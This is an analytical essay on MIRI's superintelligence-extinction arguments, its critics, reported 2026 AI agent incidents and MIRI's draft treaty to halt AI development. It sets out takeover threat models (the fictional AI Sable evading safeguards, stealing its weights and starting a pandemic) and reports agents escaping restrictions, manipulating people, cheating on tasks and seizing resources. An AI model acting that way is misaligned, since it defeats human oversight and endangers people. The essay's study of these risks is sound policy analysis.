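A superintelligence could have reasons to kill people even if it didn't hate them. People use land, energy and materials that it could use for something else, and they might build a rival to it. Bensinger and colleagues also thought that fast-growing industry could make the Earth too hot or too polluted for life within months. Some economists' reasoning suggests that even a far superior AI would gain by trading with humans. Bensinger and colleagues answered that people stopped "trading" with horses once they had cars, and turned many of the surplus horses into glue.

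To illustrate what a superintelligence could do, Yudkowsky and Soares asked readers to imagine a small nation of brilliant scientists who think ten thousand times faster than normal, and so do about two hundred years of thinking every week. They compared humanity at war with a superintelligence to a cavalry regiment of 1825 facing a modern army.

Three chapters of the book tell a story about how this might happen. An AI called Sable gets around its safeguards, steals its own weights and runs a copy that nobody is monitoring. It gains access to biology laboratories and starts a pandemic. Later it improves itself into a superintelligence and invents microscopic factories that copy themselves. It covers the Earth with power plants and solar panels, then sends probes into space.

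Kraus replied that intelligence is not the same as power. People could stop Sable at each obstacle it overcomes. Companies could guard their weights better, laboratories could improve their security, and cheap AI models could read everything a more powerful one writes. There might also be billions of other capable AI systems with reasons to stop any one system from taking over. Yudkowsky and Soares answered that people would not know how to keep those systems on their side, and that the systems might cooperate with each other instead. That answer depends on the earlier claim about training, because if alignment works even moderately well, the other systems could be a real defence.

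Kaveh objected to the comparison with chess, in which a better player will always find a way to win. In the physical world, he argued, somebody has to move enormous amounts of material, and it is hard to prepare a worldwide attack without anyone noticing. He was criticising *AI 2027*, a different scenario, but the point applies here too.

Bensinger and colleagues had accepted that a car a hundred times faster does not make grocery shopping a hundred times faster, and that experiments take time however quickly the scientist thinks. But they expected a superintelligence to plan each experiment as carefully as engineers plan a space probe, and to prefer tiny machines or engineered microbes, which can build and test things quickly. In "AGI Ruin", Yudkowsky had likewise imagined an AI that ordered proteins by email and paid someone to mix them.

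The case for rapid extinction therefore relies heavily on technology that nobody has built. Yudkowsky has been wrong about such technology before. The Guardian's *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review* (2025) quotes his claim that nanotechnology would destroy humanity "no later than 2010", but adds that a serial doom-monger can still be right. An engineered pandemic would need much less new technology, but killing everyone with one would be far harder than killing a great many people.

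### Whether there is only one chance

Engineers usually make a technology safe by letting it fail and fixing what went wrong. Yudkowsky and Soares think this will not work for superintelligence, because engineers can test an AI only while it is too weak to take over, but the safety measures have to hold once it is strong enough. They compare the problem to a space probe, which engineers can test only on Earth, and to computer security, where an intelligent opponent looks for the one case the defenders missed.

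Testing also becomes less reliable if the AI can deceive its testers. In "AGI Ruin", Yudkowsky guessed that about half of a superintelligence's alignment problems would appear only after it gained that ability.

Mechanize asked why there should be a sharp line between "before" and "after". It argued that Microsoft is too powerful for anyone to switch off easily but cannot take over the world, and that AI systems will probably pass through a similar middle stage in which people can notice and correct problems. A commenter under *A non-review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argued that the dangerous situation will differ from the safe one, but perhaps not in ways that matter, just as a machine built in America usually works in Australia.

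Yudkowsky and Soares answered with a story about people who try to enslave dragons. How fast the dragons grow up makes little difference if they all turn on their masters once fully grown. But slow growth would matter if young dragons sometimes misbehaved and people could learn from it. Yudkowsky and Soares are right that there must be a first time when an AI could win, and that no earlier test can fully reproduce it. But they have not shown that lessons from slightly weaker systems would be useless by then.

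### Reception and probabilities

The book was a *New York Times* bestseller, according to an editor's note to *How to Stop AI From Killing Humanity* (Soares, 2026). It drew praise from the actor Whoopi Goldberg, Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio. MIRI (2025) reported that *The New Yorker* had put it on a list of the year's best books so far.

Reviewers who knew the subject were less impressed. In *More Was Possible*, a review for the magazine *Asterisk*, Collier found the book more accessible than the authors' earlier writing but "significantly less coherent", with examples that did not quite make sense and premises that were left unexplained. Kraus called the book vivid and intriguing but thought its central claim unproven.

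People often quote the authors' probabilities of disaster alongside other people's, although the numbers answer different questions.

| Who | Estimate | What it refers to |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI's research leaders | over 90% | human extinction, if governments do not respond aggressively and soon |
| Yudkowsky, to the journalist Kevin Roose | 99.5% | Roose's chance of dying because of AI |
| Soares, October 2026 | over 50% | humanity having less than ten years left |
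| Geoffrey Hinton, AI researcher | 10% | AI wiping out humanity within 20 years; the figure he would give governments |
| 59 leaders in AI safety and existential risk, February 2026 | 25% (median) | extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 |

Soares's figure comes from *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn’t added to his 401(k) in a decade* (Gioino, 2026). It is lower than MIRI's 90%, but the two are compatible. For example, if there is a 60% chance that somebody builds superintelligence within ten years without an aggressive response from governments, and a 90% chance that it then kills everyone, the chance of extinction by that route is 54%.

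The survey's median is only half Soares's estimate, even though it covers a much longer period and a broader outcome, since people could permanently lose control of their future and still survive. The 59 leaders work on these risks and have no obvious reason to play them down, so most of them probably doubt at least one of MIRI's steps or expect governments to act. Hinton has also said that he actually thinks the risk is above 50%, so one person's figures can vary a great deal with the purpose of the estimate.

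### The summer of 2026

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) reviews the year since the book came out. According to this review, AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) began to escape their restrictions inside OpenAI in May, reached the internet, and by July were breaking into other companies' systems. In a similar incident, an Anthropic system manipulated people. It also describes groups of OpenAI's agents that worked together to cheat on their tasks and to gain resources and internet access. These agents argued and chose leaders, and some sacrificed themselves for others.

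These incidents support MIRI's claims about goals and training. The agents pursued their tasks in ways their developers had not intended, and gathered resources because resources were useful. Mechanize's remark that people rarely catch AI plotting now looks dated, although these agents plotted to cheat, not to kill everyone. Some of their behaviour was also strikingly human, which fits Mechanize's view of where AI systems get their drives.

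It is harder to say how common such cooperation is. In September an Anthropic researcher resigned and warned that AI could cause extinction by 2030. Linford (2026), in *An AI extinction alarm meets 481 million transcripts*, reported that Anthropic had meanwhile searched 481 million records of its systems' activity and found no evidence of coordination among agents. This is somewhat reassuring, though the search could have missed kinds of coordination that the searchers did not know how to recognise.

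The summer's events also bear on one of Kraus's complaints about the Sable story. He found it implausible that Sable's makers would hardly test it and that nobody would suspect an AI of the damage it did. People did find out about the real incidents, but slowly. OpenAI gave its first public account at the end of July, and in August outsiders learned that the incidents were much worse than it had suggested. *An OpenAI agent reached Canberra as AI oversight emerges* (Linford, 2026) reported that an agent had entered an Australian government statistics portal in June and that Australia did not hear of it for months. But the response was far from complacent, and by mid-September the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI, as well as Elon Musk, were all calling for slower development.

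Nothing that happened tested whether a superintelligence could kill everyone. In *P(doom)* (Ronacher, 2026), the software developer Armin Ronacher observed that people can still turn these systems off once they find them, and he did not think an agent was close to copying itself onto other computers to survive. He was less confident that the companies would notice in time, because they run so many agents that they can miss what some are doing.

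The incidents gave developers a chance to learn from failures that killed nobody, as critics of the "one chance" argument would expect. How much they learned is less clear, since groups of agents reportedly formed, disappeared and formed again several times over the summer.

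## The campaign for an international halt

In March 2023 an open letter called on AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. Yudkowsky did not sign it because he thought it understated the danger and asked for too little, as he explained in a *TIME* magazine article, *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* (2023). He wanted an indefinite worldwide ban on large new training runs, and thought nuclear-armed countries should accept some risk of a nuclear exchange to prevent such runs. He was not much more hopeful than he had been in "AGI Ruin", and wrote that if governments adopted such a policy, he and his partner would tell each other that a miracle had happened.

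### Why MIRI turned to policy

The article was *TIME*'s most visited page for a week, and Bourgon later gave its reception as one reason for MIRI's change of strategy. MIRI had long put more hope in solving alignment than in an international agreement, which it thought would be very hard to reach. In 2023 GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were better than some MIRI staff had expected, which suggested that dangerous AI might need few further advances. Politicians and the public also took the risk of extinction more seriously than the staff had expected. In January 2024 Bourgon announced that policy and communications would probably take priority over research. He thought the new plan was very unlikely to work, but more likely to work than any other plan he knew of.

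Bourgon had already taken the case to Congress in December 2023, when he attended one of the Senate's AI Insight Forums. The majority leader, Chuck Schumer, began by asking everyone for their probability of doomsday. In his *Written statement*, Bourgon (2023) asked for fairly modest measures, such as a registry of advanced AI chips and compulsory tests for dangerous capabilities. He also proposed a coalition of countries, led by the United States, that would not build smarter-than-human AI until scientists agreed it was safe. Its members would explore moving all the most advanced AI hardware into a few large clusters under common monitoring, with no exceptions for governments or armies. MIRI's later draft agreement largely elaborates on this idea.

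Lisa Thiergart, a MIRI staff member, dissented in a footnote to the January announcement. She thought MIRI's advantage was still in research, and that technical evidence would persuade company leaders and government scientists more effectively than philosophical arguments would persuade the public. She expected little from regulation within one to three years. So far she has been right about the halt, which no government has adopted. MIRI took up part of her suggestion in 2024, when it began the technical work on governance that produced its proposals.

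### Speaking bluntly

In May 2024 MIRI published a communications strategy, written by its communications manager. MIRI mainly wanted to reach policymakers and their staff. It also wanted to reach their advisers, especially those with national security experience, and the general public, whom elected politicians want to please. It kept talking to technical experts too, partly because they could hold it to a higher standard.

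The plan depended on MIRI's view that politicians usually compromise, and that any compromise on superintelligence would be too weak to work. MIRI expected them to pass strong enough laws only if they truly believed that the alternative would kill everyone, including their own children. It therefore rejected advice to be more diplomatic, and accepted that some people might stop inviting it to meetings.

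MIRI planned to combine lasting material, such as a website and a short book, with interviews and social media posts that would lead people to it. It decided not to organise protests or build demonstrations of frightening AI. It also wanted a spokesperson other than Yudkowsky, whose time and energy were limited. Soares and Bourgon made nearly all the appearances MIRI listed as highlights of spring 2026.

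Some readers objected to the strategy itself. One put the chance of extinction below 20% and thought MIRI's arguments were too informal to justify shutting down a whole field. Another, commenting on Bourgon's announcement, worried that MIRI would lose credibility if alignment research appeared to make progress. Someone replied that if MIRI turned out to be wrong about this, people should trust it less.

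In 2026 MIRI widened its approach by starting AI StopWatch, a daily news and commentary service that also covers jobs, robots and privacy. MIRI's *Announcing* (2026) explains that the broader coverage should make readers who have never thought about extinction more willing to consider it. The service's tagline is still "Dispatches from a world racing to extinction", but its *Against the AI Framing Multiverse* says its writers are happy to help people who want to stop the AI race for other reasons. This could bring in far more supporters, though someone who mainly fears for their job may settle for much less than a halt.

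### Four possible futures

In May 2025, the Technical Governance Team published its recommendations to governments in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025). The paper compares four ways governments might respond to advanced AI and rates the risks of each, including "lock-in", a lasting bad outcome such as a permanent global dictatorship.

| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lock-in |
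|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off switch and halt: countries build the means to stop AI development, then use them | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US national project: the US government races to build superintelligence and control it | High | Low | High | High |
| Light touch: private companies continue with little regulation | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threat of sabotage: rival countries deter each other from going too far | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

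A national project would have to keep its lead, avoid provoking a war, solve alignment quickly and then not abuse its power. Under light-touch regulation, companies would race each other, foreign governments could steal their models, and openly released models could help terrorists make biological weapons. Countries could slow each other down through sabotage, but only while each could see what its rivals were doing and disrupt it in time.

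Barnett and Scher preferred the first scenario because it would give researchers time, perhaps decades, to learn how to build superintelligence safely. They knew governments did not yet want a halt, so they mainly asked for an off switch, the legal and technical means to stop dangerous development if governments later chose to. An off switch is easier to defend than the halt itself, since someone who doubts MIRI's predictions may still want the option.

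The table makes the halt look somewhat better than it should. Barnett and Scher rated each scenario mainly as they had described it, and they described a halt that countries agree on and enforce. They listed "difficult to implement" as a drawback but did not raise any of the four risk ratings because of it. A government choosing what to attempt would also have to consider what happens if the attempt fails.

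### The draft agreement

In November 2025 the team published *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a full draft treaty with a commentary. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues presented a shorter version at a conference in 2026. They described their numbers as best guesses that negotiators would need to revise.

The United States and China would lead the agreement as the first two members of an executive council, which could act only if both agreed. A technical body under the council would run inspections and update the rules. Other countries would have a reason to join, because only members could own large numbers of AI chips. Taiwan, which makes most of these chips, could promise to follow the rules without signing, as it already does with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

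The agreement would limit compute, the number of processing operations that go into an AI model. It would also limit how many chips, measured against Nvidia's H100, anyone could keep outside monitored buildings.

| Activity | Size | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Training a new model | up to 10²² operations | Allowed |
| Training a new model | 10²² to 10²⁴ | Needs approval and monitoring |
| Training a new model | above 10²⁴ | Banned |
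| Further training of a model older than the agreement | above 10²³ | Banned |
| Keeping AI chips together | more than the equivalent of 16 H100s | Only in a declared, monitored facility |

The ban would cover even some new models trained with less computation than existing ones such as DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train. People could keep using these existing models, and the technical body could make exceptions for work such as self-driving cars and medicine.

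Suppose a company wants to train a new model with 3 × 10²³ operations on 1,000 H100s. At the efficiency assumed in the draft's commentary, each chip performs about 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, so the run takes about three and a half days. The company must use a declared facility and submit its code, its data and an estimate of the compute. American and Chinese inspectors must both be present, check that the run uses only methods on an approved list, and approve it in writing. The technical body can ask for copies of the unfinished model and pause the run if something looks dangerous.

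The company could not spend the same compute on improving DeepSeek-V3, because the limit for older models is 10²³ operations. It might try to train the new model secretly on 16 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025 and would not need to be declared. That would take about 220 days, and reaching 10²⁴ operations would take two years. The limit on chips therefore makes small-scale cheating very slow but does not rule it out.

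Members would also ban research that makes general AI easier to train, makes AI chips more efficient or helps people train models across scattered computers. Nobody could fund, teach or publish the prohibited research. Scher and colleagues admitted that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but saw no other way to stop AI from improving on a fixed amount of compute. To check compliance, inspectors could interview researchers and track where they work. The leading companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, according to an estimate in the commentary.

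Each country would have 120 days to find and register its large clusters. Owners could keep their chips, but inspectors, cameras and measurements of power use would show what the chips were doing. New chips would be fairly easy to track, since one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced ones. Whistleblowers could get asylum abroad. A country would have to open a suspected site within 24 hours of the council calling for an inspection.

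Members would first respond to violations with diplomacy and sanctions. As a last resort they could use cyberattacks, seize chips or bomb data centres, even in countries that had never joined, and other members would promise not to retaliate. A country could leave with a year's notice, but would have to give up its large clusters and chip-making equipment.

The halt would last until AI development was no longer catastrophically dangerous. Scher and colleagues suggested several possible tests, including years of success in alignment research, agreement among experts that the methods work on superintelligence, and a cautious development project under global monitoring. Governments could also insist on dealing with unemployment or concentrated power before lifting the halt.

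### Better algorithms

The limits on compute would gradually become less effective if algorithms kept improving. Scher and colleagues cited an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls to a third each year. At that rate, a level that takes 10²⁶ operations to reach today would take 10²⁴ in a little over four years, and would no longer be covered by the ban. After another four years, it would not even need monitoring. Ho and colleagues, in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025), estimated that efficiency improves about sixfold a year, which would shorten each period to about two and a half years.

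Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, made the problem look more serious in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026). He wrote that recent progress had come more from better algorithms than from extra compute, and that Anthropic had trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. Outsiders had usually overestimated how much compute the models took to train.

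MIRI's reply is the ban on research and the technical body's power to lower the limits. Kaplan's article partly supports this reply, since he also called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Scarcer chips would also slow the search for better algorithms.

The reply is weaker if AI systems can do the research themselves. The draft lets people keep using existing models, which, according to its commentary, did not obviously seem able to speed up AI development much as of August 2025. In 2026 more than a thousand employees of AI companies signed a letter saying that the leading companies believed they could be close to automating AI research. If the companies are right, inspectors would have to monitor what people use models for as well as how they train them, which Scher and colleagues accepted would take more invasive measures. A treaty focused mainly on training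 will become less adequate the longer governments wait.

### Refusal and cheating

China might refuse to join a halt. MIRI responds to this concern with a memo, updated in October 2026, that collects statements supporting global AI governance made by the Chinese government and prominent figures since 2017. The American and Chinese governments also began a dialogue on AI in 2026 (AI Safety Newsletter, 2026). The statements and the dialogue are encouraging, but supporting governance in general is much easier than letting American inspectors approve Chinese training runs.

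A country might also join and cheat. According to the draft's commentary, intelligence agencies could easily find a site with 100,000 AI chips and could probably find one with 10,000; detection is uncertain at 1,000 and would be difficult below 100. That is good enough to catch a secret project on today's scale, but not one that needs far less compute.

The council must also agree unanimously to inspect a suspected site, so China could block an inspection in China and the United States could block one at home. Each country would then have to rely on its own spies and, in the end, on the threat of force. Between the two countries that matter most, the agreement could start to resemble the threat of sabotage, which Barnett and Scher had rated as having a high risk of war. A promise not to retaliate would be hard to rely on if one nuclear power had just bombed another's data centres.

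### Stopping alone and stopping forever

Some campaigners want companies to stop without waiting for a treaty. According to *MIRI Newsletter #125*, marchers in San Francisco in March 2026 asked the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI to promise a pause if every other major laboratory agreed to one. MIRI thinks an unconditional stop would achieve less. Scher and colleagues estimated that if the United States stopped alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China stopped too but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, someone else would probably catch up within a couple of years. Six months could still be valuable if governments used the time to negotiate.

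Another worry is that a halt would never end. MIRI says it would be a tragedy if humanity never built superintelligence, but Bourgon conceded in his announcement that regulators might struggle to tell when it was safe to continue. He also reported that Yudkowsky and Soares did not think people should attempt alignment at their present level of intelligence and would rather enhance human minds first, which could take a very long time.

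The draft makes this worry more reasonable, because either the United States or China could veto any loosening of the limits. The halt would then continue by default, and one government could prolong it for reasons unrelated to safety. Scher and colleagues were at least as worried that a halt might collapse early if leaders came to fear a secret project more than an open race. They also granted that a shorter pause, of perhaps five years, might reduce the risk substantially.

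In *AI Radar #27*, the blogger behind Against Moloch called MIRI's plan "draconian" but thought that disagreements about the future of AI were mainly about facts. That seems right here, because a halt that might last for decades is a terrible choice if the chance of extinction is tiny, but a fairly good one at the 10% that Scher and colleagues used to make their case.

### How much influence MIRI has had

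MIRI's influence is easiest to trace with Senator Bernie Sanders, whom Yudkowsky and Soares briefed on superintelligence in early 2026. On 30 April he hosted an online forum on the "existential threat" of AI and called for countries to cooperate as they had on nuclear weapons. He also cited many other experts, so the briefing may only have strengthened a view he already held. Representative Brad Sherman had held up Yudkowsky and Soares's book at a hearing in January. But more than two years after Bourgon's visit, Sanders told his audience that there had been "no serious discussion about this existential threat" in the Senate.

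People inside the AI companies had also been paying attention. In 2025 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, described MIRI's work on how to stop AI progress in issue 421 of his newsletter, *Import AI*. In June 2026 Anthropic wrote that it would be good for the world to have the option to slow or pause frontier development. OpenAI had not yet told the public about the summer's incidents, so alarm about them cannot explain Anthropic's statement.

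The employees' letter asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI development. Clark introduced it with "After the warning shots come the pleas". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that 1,224 people had signed and that OpenAI and Anthropic had endorsed it. The request is close to MIRI's off switch but much further from its halt. It may owe something to MIRI, but people who expect to automate their own research have their own reason to want a way to slow AI development.

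The biggest change in public opinion came after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September, accusing AI companies of "gambling with our lives" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"*). Mowshowitz wrote in *AI #185* that people had already begun to admit they thought AI might kill everyone, and that Coxon led many more to do so. In describing the new global conversation that autumn, MIRI pointed to Coxon, company heads, employees and the summer's incidents.

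MIRI also issued a policy statement by Aaron Scher, which Bourgon, Soares and Yudkowsky endorsed on its behalf. Scher wrote that MIRI had warned of extinction for more than two decades, but that the policy world had learned of the danger only recently. This suggests that MIRI had little influence on governments before 2026. It is more consistent with a hope Bourgon expressed in January 2024, that early policy work would prove useful if a serious but survivable AI disaster made politicians more alarmed. MIRI had a draft treaty ready when their alarm did grow. In November the midterm elections favoured candidates who supported AI regulation, according to the AI Safety Newsletter, but few forms of regulation come close to a halt.
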